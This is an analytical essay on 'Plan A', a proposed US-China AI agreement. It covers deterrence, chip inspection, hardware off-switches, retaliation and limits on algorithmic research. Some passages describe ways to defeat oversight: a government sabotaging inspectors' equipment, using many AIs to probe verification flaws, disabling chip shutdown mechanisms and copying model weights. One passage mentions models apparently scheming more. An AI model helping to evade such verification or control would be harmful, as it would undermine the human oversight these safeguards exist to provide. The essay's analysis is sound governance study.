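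Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes the situation between the US and China. MAIM targets particular projects, and its designers want to spare data centers that only run consumer services. A hacker who ruins a training run may leave every chip working, so MAIM can interrupt a dangerous use of compute without removing any. Plan A would remove nearly all the chips added since the deal, including those of the country that was betrayed, whereas a country that sabotages its rival under MAIM keeps its own data centers unless the rival retaliates.

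MAIM depends on governments being frightened enough to attack. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which collects arguments for and against such deterrence, begins with the premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone had superintelligence. If Chinese leaders expected a smaller loss, they would have much less reason to risk a war. *To MAIM or not to MAIM*, a LessWrong post, calls MAIM unrealistic and warns that the AI race increases the incentive to strike a competitor's infrastructure first. It recommends making systems harder to destroy, whereas Plan A puts data centers where the rival can easily destroy them.

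### How many chips inspectors would miss

An army can destroy only the chips it knows about. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. A member of Plan A's team estimates that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. The team thinks the figure for an American project would be similar, but has studied it less closely. In the Plan A story, the world has computing power equal to about 200 million Nvidia H100 chips at the start of 2029. The untraced 1.5 percent would equal 3 million H100s, and a covert project's 0.5 percent would equal 1 million.

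Estimates of chip smuggling give a rough check on these numbers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's. That 3 percent is twice the share that inspectors are expected to miss. Indictments and news reports account for fewer than half of the smuggled chips.

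The comparison is somewhat unfair to Plan A, because selling the banned chips is legal inside China and the Chinese government had no duty to help American officials enforce the ban. Under the deal, China would have to declare its chips and admit inspectors. But the smugglers were mostly private traders and companies, while a government that wanted to cheat could use its police, army and intelligence services to hide chips.

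Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Inspectors with sales records could make the same comparison and learn that about 50,000 processors may be missing, but not where they are. Epoch AI doesn't treat the case as proven and says it's possible that none of them went to China.

Other estimates are just as uncertain. CNAS (2025) put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). That range is 3 million wide, which is 15 percent of the article's world total of 20 million. Much of the uncertainty arises because the estimators lack companies' private records, and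 the China total includes foreign chips that Chinese customers use over the internet. Inspectors with full access should do much better, but to reach 98.5 percent they would need nearly complete and honest records.

Hidden chips would also matter more after the two countries destroyed the rest. One Plan A author wants the reserves to be small enough not to be dangerous. If they equaled 20 million H100s, a tenth of the 2029 stock, China's 8 percent share would be 1.6 million. A hidden stock of 1 million would add little to China's compute while the deal lasted, but would increase what it had left afterward by more than 60 percent. Larger reserves would make the hidden chips less important, but would also leave more compute for a race.

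### Catching a breach within days

Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to check what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into confirming that the declared work follows the rules and confirming that no large amount of computing is happening elsewhere or undeclared. The paper describes six methods that could each, if fully developed, provide evidence on both.

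| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The chip keeps a signed record of the programs it runs | People may hack the chip, and its maker may be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | A separate device copies the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | Nobody has shown that the analysis works reliably |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors repeat part of the declared work and check that it accounts for all the computing | A cheat may be able to disguise code and data |
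| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations safely | Loyal staff may say nothing |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | Spies and intercepted messages reveal hidden work | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The methods that rely on people are the closest to ready. The technical methods are less mature, and Baker and colleagues expect that people could evade them until researchers make substantial progress. Astral Codex Ten is more optimistic and says the technology Plan A needs would be ready in one or two years.

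How much whistleblowers would help depends on whom the cheating government employs. Suppose a secret project has 500 staff, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is about 92 percent. If the government picks people who are ten times less likely to talk, that chance falls to 22 percent. Either way, any report might come months after the breach.

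Inspectors could take too long to discover a violation. Baker and colleagues studied how to verify projects that use thousands of chips for several months, while Davidson worries about a breach that could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. Discovering every violation within a month would be excellent for the projects Baker and colleagues studied, but could be too late to stop the breach Davidson describes.

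Davidson describes how a government might prepare by first undermining the inspectors' equipment, then secretly improving its AI as fast as possible. It would keep copying the new weights and algorithms elsewhere, and get ready to defend its own data centers and destroy its rival's as soon as the rival noticed. It could also use millions of AIs, each as capable as a human expert, to look for flaws in the inspection system. Davidson would require all AIs to refuse such work, but admits this is tricky because the people improving the system also need to study its flaws.

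Plan A's limit on outgoing data would make the theft of a five-terabyte file of model weights take 58 days, but a government that bypassed the limit could copy the file in about 11 hours over an ordinary gigabit connection. The government could then run the model on its reserve chips after losing its data centers. The algorithms would take even less time to copy, so destroying the data centers might return the world to its old level of compute without removing the cheating government's lead.

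A reader on Forethought's site replied that good enough verification of compute would solve most of these problems. It would certainly help with the first, since a government that expects its rival to notice within minutes has little time to gain or copy anything, but verification wouldn't make the rival respond.

### Turning the chips off first

The "continue" messages might let the two countries respond to suspicious activity without immediately destroying anything. If China saw something suspicious, it could stop sending the messages, and the American chips would go idle while inspectors investigated. If the alarm was false, China could resume them, and the US would have lost a few days of computing. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar series of steps when evidence is unclear: asking for an explanation, investigating, demanding a temporary pause, and imposing a partial penalty.

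A pause would cost far less than demolition, so a hesitant government would be more likely to order one. But a pause relies on security features inside the chips, the method that most worries Baker and colleagues. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component. In 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in security technologies from Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers can repair some flaws with a software update, but flaws in the hardware usually last as long as the chip, so fixing them could mean replacing millions of chips.

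Devices have become somewhat harder to tamper with. Hobbyists used to break the security on iPhones routinely, and publicly known methods now work only on phones that haven't been updated for years. But a phone's owner is a weaker opponent than a government that has the chips in its own buildings and years to study them. Davidson thinks such a government might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism. Its rival would find out only when the rival stopped sending messages to the chips and they kept running.

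After that, the rival would have to use force, and again a delay of a few days could be fatal. The cheat could disrupt its rival's military and fly in troops to defend the data centers. Davidson suggests banning American forces from the area near Mongolia and applying the same rule to other countries. This would make an airlift slower and more obvious, but the US could still defend its data centers with cyberattacks or by threatening something else China values.

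The arrangement gets harder with a third power. If Europe caught up, some of its data centers would probably have to be within reach of the US and others within reach of China. The US could no longer destroy all of Europe's compute by itself and would have to trust China to do its part. China and Europe could also cheat together, and the US couldn't stop them.

A government could use a working off switch as a threat in an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve a shutdown. In another version, the rival could see each permission but not refuse it. This would prevent blackmail, but it would also remove the quick pause. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks Plan A's switch is one of the less dangerous kinds. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he thinks it is better for a few governments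 to be able to shut down everyone's compute than to be able to cut off their enemies while exempting themselves.

### The choice facing the betrayed side

Davidson's greatest worry is that a government able to destroy its rival's data centers would decide not to. Suppose the US breaks the deal and China finds out in time. China can destroy the American data centers and lose its own, or it can leave both countries' data centers intact and race the US.

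Destroying the new data centers would immediately and certainly harm Chinese companies and citizens, and it may not help China win. In Plan A's 2040, the US has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent, a lead of a little under two to one. If both countries lose their new data centers and fall back on their reserves, the US lead grows to ten to one. The US may also have saved a copy elsewhere of the better AI it built while cheating.

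The threat of destroying the new data centers should restrain China more than it restrains the US, because if China cheated, the US could destroy them and increase its advantage from 2:1 to 10:1. The two countries could fix this imbalance by giving China a larger share of the reserves, but American leaders would then be agreeing to give up their old advantage even if the deal failed.

China might still prefer destruction because slowing the race would give it more time to negotiate or sabotage the American project, and would give people a better chance of keeping control of whatever AI the race produced. Whether that is worth losing the data centers and falling further behind depends on how dangerous China's leaders think a fast race would be. If destroying the chips lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 30 percentage points, it is worthwhile as long as the catastrophe would be more than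 about three times as bad as those losses. If it lowers the chance by only 1 point, the catastrophe has to be 100 times as bad. A government that believed the first estimate would probably choose destruction, while one that believed the second might easily decide to race. A new president could be enough to move a country from one estimate to the other.

Davidson compares this with nuclear deterrence and finds the comparison discouraging. The US doesn't launch nuclear weapons at Russia, because Russia would launch its own in return. Similarly, the US wouldn't destroy China's data centers, because China would then destroy America's. Plan A requires somebody to destroy the chips, and fear of retaliation would deter them from doing it.

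The comparison changes if breaking the deal corresponds to launching the first missile, and destroying data centers to the retaliation. Nuclear deterrence then has a similar weakness, since retaliating doesn't bring back the cities a country has already lost. Governments have nonetheless believed that their rivals would retaliate. But a breach of an AI deal may be hard to distinguish from a software fault, and it doesn't kill anyone at first. The betrayed country also still has its own data centers, and would lose them by responding. For these reasons, its threat is less believable than a nuclear one, though it could still have some effect.

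A threat can prevent cheating even if the rival might not carry it out. Let G be what a government gains by cheating if its rival does nothing, L what it loses if the rival destroys its data centers, and q the chance that the rival does so. Cheating doesn't pay if

q > G / (G + L)

If the loss is three times the gain, a 25 percent chance of destruction is enough to deter a government from cheating. If the government thinks superintelligence would let it dominate the world, the gain may be nine times the loss, and the chance that its rival acts would have to be at least 90 percent. Copying the model weights to another location reduces the government's loss, which makes cheating even more attractive.

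A low chance that the chips would be destroyed is a bigger problem if the deal ends anyway. The two governments might stop trusting each other even if neither had secretly cheated, and the chips would then be available for a race unless someone destroyed them. A 25 percent chance of destruction might have been enough to prevent a breach, but it would leave the chips in place three times out of four.

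Davidson suggests removing the hesitation by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centers when they detect a violation, without asking a person. This would make the threat more believable, but it would require extraordinarily few false alarms. If a system checked 1,000 data centers once a day and wrongly reported a violation once in every million checks, it would order an unnecessary attack about every two years and nine months. Governments could reduce the danger by letting the system pause chips but not bomb data centers. But if the off switch failed, people would have to order the bombing, and the hesitation would return.

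### Factories and robots

Davidson points out that factories could soon replace the destroyed chips, so the two countries would also have to destroy the factories and the robots that could build new ones.

To allow computing power to be taken away again, Plan A confines each country's chip factories and robots to special economic zones that its rival can easily destroy. But by the late 2030s these zones would contain most of the physical economy. A president who ordered the destruction would give up most of the country's machines and industry because the other side had broken a rule about AI.

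Carrying out the threat would therefore do more damage every year. In the early 2030s, the two countries would lose new data centers and the factories that supplied them, but would keep most of the economy they had before the deal. By 2040 the same order could cause a collapse. The danger from the chips would also be greatest then, so governments would have the most reason to destroy them when doing so would cause the most harm. Building fewer chips and robots, or keeping hospitals, power grids and food production independent of the zones, would make the threat easier to believe, but it would also give up some of the economic growth that Plan A offers as a reason to sign.

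### What governments have given up before

Rivals have destroyed valuable equipment under a treaty. In 1987 the US and the Soviet Union agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to ban all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the US 846, and each had sent inspectors to check the other's work. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the US, so a country will sometimes agree to give up more than its rival.

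The treaty is weaker evidence that governments would destroy data centers in an emergency. The two countries eliminated the 2,692 missiles over three years, while relations were improving. Plan A would require governments to destroy data centers much faster, just after relations had collapsed. The missiles also earned no money, and both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons.

Their response to an alleged violation was much slower. In 2014 the US publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The US left the treaty in 2019, and neither country destroyed the other's missiles in response. A similar five-year delay under Plan A would leave plenty of time for an intelligence explosion.

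An article from NIPP, an American defense think tank, objects to the comparison with arms control. It argues that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, while AI is a general-purpose technology that countries use to compete across their entire economies. This is a good reason to expect more resistance to destroying chips than to destroying missiles, but it doesn't show that inspectors couldn't count chips.

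Recent US policy on chip exports provides more direct evidence about political pressure. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a license to sell China Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules. Epoch AI reports that China had already imported almost $18 billion worth. The US lifted the restriction in July. In December the Trump administration opened a way for companies to get licenses to export another Nvidia chip, the H200, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The article adds that limits on compute might reportedly be negotiated at a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

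Davidson attributes the government's retreat to Nvidia's lobbying, and expects the pressure against destroying data centers, factories and robots to be orders of magnitude greater. Much more money is certainly at stake. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, report that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. That is 37 times the value of the H20 chips China had imported, and the US would have to destroy more than one year's spending buys.

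The export dispute isn't a close test of Plan A, because nobody had caught China starting an intelligence explosion. Governments can also become stricter. Epoch AI reports that the US introduced export controls on advanced chips in October 2022, then tightened and expanded them a year later. China restricted imports of the H20 after the US had allowed sales again, even though Chinese companies had been buying the chip in large quantities. It was willing to forgo useful chips when it saw a reason to, but a country gives up much less by refusing new chips than by destroying ones it already depends on.

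## Whether algorithmic progress can be slowed

Under Plan A, governments would have to be willing to destroy data centers, and for years beforehand they would also have to prevent most AI progress from coming from better methods. Davidson's plan lets methods improve, but only slowly, so it also fails if nobody can control the pace of research.

### What drives progress now

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what AI models can do. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar point on X. According to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), McCandlish said that more efficient training lets a model reach a higher level with the same compute or less. backslashN adds that, by McCandlish's account, the limit of 10^26 operations for most of Anthropic's 2026 models includes reinforcement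 learning as well as pretraining.

Only two years earlier, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had concluded that recent gains probably came mostly from growth in compute. Both statements could have been right when they were made, but outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that the company's progress has doubled in speed, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company wanted to remove details that could help other developers go faster. If those details could help them, even a description of a laboratory's methods can leak some of its progress.

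Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about twofold to 60-fold a year. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which is based on the models that set a new low for the training compute used to reach each level of capability.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
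| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pretraining, 2012–2023, extrapolated from experiments | 2.1-fold | 3.1 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023, from published models | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Algorithmic progress in a model that ties it to compute | 3.5-fold | 1.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Overall capability across many tests | 6-fold | 1.3 years |
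| MIRI | Catching up with a level someone has already reached, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 7 to 10 months |

A critic on LessWrong replied that MIRI's result depends heavily on a few models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. This makes the next developer to reach the same level look extremely efficient. That is a good reason not to use MIRI's figure for progress at the frontier, but the higher figure may be closer to the true rate for a covert project, which is often trying to catch up.

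Even the sixfold rate would be a problem for a plan meant to have chips supply most of the progress. In the Plan A scenario, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year until 2033 and about 1.6-fold a year after that. If the compute used in training runs grew at the same rates and algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, chips would supply 47 percent of the progress, measured in orders of magnitude, in the first period and only 20 percent in the second. For chips to supply half of it after 2033, regulators would have to slow algorithmic improvement to 1.6-fold a year, about a quarter of its present speed on that scale. For chips to supply three quarters, algorithms could improve by only 17 percent a year.

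Research might also be moving faster than these figures assume when regulators first act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's range for the recent acceleration as 1.3- to 3-fold and says METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

### How much algorithms owe to compute

If a slowdown in the supply of chips also slowed research, a government wouldn't have to restrain research directly. The best evidence on this comes from experiments that measure how much a method gains from scale.

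In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, most of them at MIT, replaced components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. They also trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes to see whether the gap between them widened as the models grew.

The modern transformer's advantage was roughly 6- to 8-fold at 10^15 operations and grew with scale. Extrapolating to a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which was large for 2023, gives a 352-fold gain from the switch from LSTMs to transformers alone and a gain of about 3,360-fold from all the improvements together.

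That extrapolation is very long, spanning seven factors of ten. If a method's advantage is estimated to grow steadily from 6-fold to 350-fold over that range, it would reach only about 130-fold if the true growth rate were a quarter lower, and about 970-fold if it were a quarter higher. The paper also gives two different totals, 6,930-fold in the abstract and 3,360-fold in the main text. Few researchers have tried to tune large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

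Gundlach and colleagues' most useful finding for policy, which doesn't depend on the exact numbers, is that the measured pace of progress depends on which old method researchers compare new models with. Successive large transformers that use a technique called mixture of experts gain about 63 percent in efficiency every year compared with LSTMs, but have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers. The methods stay the same in this example, and only the training runs get bigger. Someone who forecasts that algorithms would keep improving at the historical rate during a freeze could therefore be counting growth in compute as growth in algorithms.

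Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested the same idea on two sizes of a small language model. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain:

gain = compute needed with the old method / compute needed with the new method

In one set of experiments, three improvements that researchers expected to help at every scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. Methods they expected to need large scale made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. Both models were too small to show the large gains that such methods might give at greater scale. Epoch AI puts the larger model at about 165 million parameters.

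For the large gains, Sanderson and colleagues relied on published results. In one comparison, the best older system for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10^19 operations to train, and a transformer that did at least as well took 3.3 × 10^18, a 23-fold gain. They estimate the transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* put it at about 7-fold, and the MIT extrapolation at 352-fold. The estimates differ partly because of scale and partly because of method, so a regulator could not rely on any single one to predict the gain from a comparable discovery.

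In Epoch AI's account of the experiments, Henry Josephson, one of the researchers, guesses that methods that need scale have supplied perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain. A catalog of past innovations concludes that half of them would have been possible under very strict limits, such as eight H100 chips or the compute used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the first weighs innovations by size and the second only counts them. A strict cap on compute could leave half of the discoveries possible and still prevent most of the gain.

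Another objection, from Davidson, is that researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson grants this but replies that leading laboratories now call an experiment small when it uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. A freeze at today's level would let them keep those chips. It would limit the largest experiments but not the mid-sized ones, which may be enough to identify many good methods.

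Davidson (2026) also argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that scale only slightly inflates companies' own measurements of algorithmic progress. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the company calculates a gain of just over threefold. To remove the effect of scale, it should train a model with the 2026 methods but only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

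On those numbers, a freeze would take away only a modest part of a year's algorithmic progress. The MIT results are compatible with this because they cover far more growth in compute. If training runs grow threefold every year, they are 59,000 times larger after a decade. A freeze that has little effect on researchers in its first year could therefore slow them a great deal by its tenth.

### What happens when a model freezes the chips

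The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become superintelligent. In a LessWrong post, a member of the group used the model with Kokotajlo's settings to estimate what would happen if the compute for experiments and training stopped growing.

| When compute stops growing | AI automates coding | Time from then to superintelligence |
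|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

A freeze that stops laboratories from getting more chips delays automated coding by about nine years if it starts in 2027, and by about one year if it starts in 2029. Laboratories keep the chips they already have, and by 2029 those are nearly enough to automate coding. In 2027, laboratories still need several more years of growth in their chip supply.

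The forecaster explained the long delay using a model in which ten times as much compute for experiments increases research effort about 2.5-fold. That compute was growing two- to threefold a year, which raised effort by 30 to 55 percent annually, while growth in the human workforce added only 10 to 20 percent. So about 70 percent of the growth in effort came from compute. A freeze removes that part, but the effect builds up gradually because researchers keep the chips they already have. Averaged over the first 12 years, algorithms improve at about half the usual pace. Models also stop gaining from larger training runs, which roughly halves overall progress again, to about a quarter of its usual pace.

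This calculation leaves out AI systems that do research and could partly make up for the missing chips. But these systems would themselves need chips to run on and to test their ideas, and the forecaster thought these effects might roughly cancel out. In the full model, adding coding labor alone can raise research effort at most 15-fold.

The group has since shortened its forecasts and now expects AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, so the 2030 starting point is out of date. A freeze at the start of 2027 would now come very close to the automated coding milestone, as the 2029 freeze did in the earlier runs. Under the model, it would therefore probably delay that milestone by much closer to one year than nine. It could still lengthen the time from automated coding to superintelligence, which roughly tripled even with the late freeze.

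Whitfill and colleagues find that a milder change also causes a substantial delay. They use OpenAI's own projections to 2030, in which the company's compute grows more slowly than before. They project that AI able to succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, with longer delays for longer tasks. This scenario involves no enforcement, which suggests that slower growth in chips matters even without a ban. The delay would shrink if AI systems sped up AI research.

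### Deciding which methods to ban

Chip production continues under Plan A, so the plan can't depend on a chip shortage to slow research. It relies on regulators to decide which methods companies may use.

In one example from the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising early results in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI keep learning on the job after its release. The method would be very valuable, but safety tests done before release would no longer cover everything the model learns. It would also help any covert project. Chinese regulators want to allow the method and American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain and threaten until both countries agree to a ban. More generally, governments in the scenario ban whatever most countries consider unsafe, with each country's view weighted by its bargaining power.

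A critic of the AI Futures Project objected on LessWrong that the plan describes in detail how each country could destroy the other's compute, but gives no procedure for settling a disagreement before it gets that far. Countries usually sign agreements to reduce what they have to fight over, as they did when they gave the World Trade Organization a system for settling disputes. Leaders in Beijing or Washington would want to know how a dispute would end before they gave a rival such power over their economies. The critic also doubted that anyone could design a procedure both would accept, because a tie-breaking vote that suits one country is unlikely to suit the other.

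One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose. The author would welcome a better proposal, but thought that open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise case by case. That may be true, but improvising takes time, and companies could adopt a method while officials were still discussing it.

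Another LessWrong commenter imagined how this might happen. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a dataset that makes its AI more pleasant to use, and the Indian regulator approves it. Academics begin to suspect that the model has also become smarter. The American regulator has only 200 staff, many other complaints, and no clear test result to cite. By the time it makes progress with its Indian counterpart, a European company and two American ones have probably copied the method. A month later, researchers find signs that models may be scheming more, and the regulator takes another month to ask the president to act.

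The story isn't evidence, but it describes a difficulty that doesn't arise in the continual-learning example. Continual learning is an obvious breakthrough, whereas much progress comes from smaller improvements. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that laboratories frequently find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. If small gains multiplied perfectly, 13 improvements of 1.2-fold would produce a larger gain than one of 10-fold, and a regulator would have to catch most of them.

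In practice, the gains from small improvements overlap. Gundlach and colleagues replaced four parts of a modern transformer with older versions. Measured one at a time, the newer parts implied a combined gain of 3.4-fold, but together they gave 1.3-fold. This helps regulators, who could let many minor improvements through and concentrate on big changes in design. But some big changes are hard to recognize early, because a method that works best at large scale may look useless in a small test. Regulators would have the best chance of spotting one when a company first tried it in a large run, which inspectors would be watching anyway.

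The commenter doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold this way, and expected the companies and countries most willing to bend the rules to gain an advantage. A twofold slowdown would reduce a sixfold yearly gain to about 2.4-fold. Under Plan A's schedule, chips would then supply 64 percent of progress until 2033, but only 34 percent afterward. Rules this strong could therefore make chips the main source of progress during the rapid build-out, but not during the later years, when AI would be most capable.

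### Limiting the compute that research may use

Under a cap on research compute, officials limit how much computing a company may use to improve its AI. The company decides which ideas to test, so the cap avoids most arguments about particular methods.

The case for it has become stronger since METR's report, which attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), Tadepalli argues that this gives too little credit to chips. Researchers who use AI can write more experiments, but they need more compute to run them, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more. Tadepalli uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

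software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labor here includes work done by AI. If labor and compute both double, progress doubles too, and the extra compute accounts for much of the increase. Tadepalli concludes that AI itself accounts for less than 50 percent of the acceleration, which favors rules that restrict research compute.

The same equation gives a rough estimate of a cap's effect. In Larsen and Dean's example, research on new capabilities falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's compute. If labor stayed the same, progress would fall to 58 percent of its former speed, and a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would become 2.8-fold. But AI researchers also run on chips, and Larsen and Dean count their computing as part of the research. If all the labor shrank in proportion to the compute, progress would fall to 30 percent of its former speed, and the yearly gain would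 be 1.7-fold. That larger slowdown is close to what Plan A would need after 2033 for chips to supply half of the progress.

A cap on the share of compute used for research also becomes less effective as a company adds chips. If the company's total compute grew threefold a year, 19 percent of the total would equal the original amount of research compute after about 13 months, or after nine months at the fivefold rate of Plan A's early years. A fixed share would keep working under a freeze on chips, but under Plan A governments would have to lower the share every year or limit the absolute amount of research compute.

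Larsen and Dean would have each company log every job on its chips, including who ran it and what code or data it used, so that auditors have records to check. People and AI classifiers would sort the jobs, counting work that improves both safety and capability as capability research. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says don't improve capabilities.

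The boundary between research and other work is hard to draw. A company could label an experiment as safety work, run it on somebody else's chips, or train on the answers its AI gives to customers. Larsen and Dean say the basic version of their method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using its allowed 19 percent for research could really be using 25 percent, nearly a third more.

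Laboratories have begun to supply some of the necessary information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute, how much of their research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures and a plan to let outside evaluators monitor them. The think tank IFP suggests moving compute from AI research to safety work or to customers once that research passes a threshold of automation. IFP notes that AI might still improve much faster under this limit than it does today, so the limit would control an acceleration rather than prevent one.

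A tax would use the same records but let companies decide how much research to do. If the tax on each hour of research computing equaled the cost of the chips for that hour, a company with a fixed budget could buy half as many hours. The company would drop its least promising experiments first, which is more efficient than having officials choose them. But a company that expected superintelligence to make it enormously rich might raise more money and pay the tax. A cap gives governments more certainty about the quantity of research, and in a slowdown that certainty matters more than efficiency.

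Neither instrument distinguishes well between dangerous and harmless ideas. A cap slows research on both neuralese and readable reasoning unless officials treat them differently. Governments could combine a general cap with bans on a few methods that clearly defeat safety checks, such as continual learning in the Plan A example. This would leave them far fewer disputes to settle than controlling algorithmic progress only by approving and banning methods.

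### A method that needs little compute

All of this assumes that important research will keep needing many chips. *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, warns that another discovery as important as the transformer could make powerful AI trainable on ordinary consumer hardware. For that reason, they also want to stop research into more efficient algorithms.

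One LessWrong commenter considered this the main weakness of Plan A, saying the plan would do nothing to prevent research into a fundamentally more efficient way of learning. A defender called that overstated because Plan A includes strong efforts to slow algorithmic progress. The defender also thought a small laboratory was unlikely to find such a method because, in the defender's view, about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

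That percentage offers limited reassurance, because it describes what researchers found while compute was growing rapidly and they had every reason to look for methods that made good use of it. Gundlach and colleagues also found that a few design changes account for most of the gains, with long periods of minor improvement in between. An average over that history is a poor guide to when the next big change will come or how much compute it will need.

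A shortage of chips might even push developers to find methods that need fewer of them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours under American export controls, while Meta used about 31 million hours on better chips for a model that performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. According to Epoch AI, the methods that helped DeepSeek most also work best at scale. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company's problem was the ban on chips, not money. So developers can do more with fewer chips, but this case doesn't show that they can manage with very few.

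Another commenter argued that if researchers already had a recipe for superintelligence and ten years to study it, they would find a way to run it in a single data center, but that discovering the recipe there would be much harder. Researchers learn what works partly by watching how larger and larger models behave during training. If that is right, a cap on compute protects mainly by delaying the discovery. Once a large project has found the recipe, the cap offers much less protection, since later developers can skip the compute-intensive search.

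Steady progress could eventually have the same effect as a breakthrough. If efficiency improved sixfold a year at every scale, a week's training on 16 H100 chips would match one of today's runs of 10^26 operations in a little over five years. At the 2.1-fold rate from the MIT study, it would take more than 12 years, and probably longer, because that rate includes gains that small projects don't get. A ten-year slowdown would therefore end before that point at the 2.1-fold rate, but well after it at the sixfold rate.
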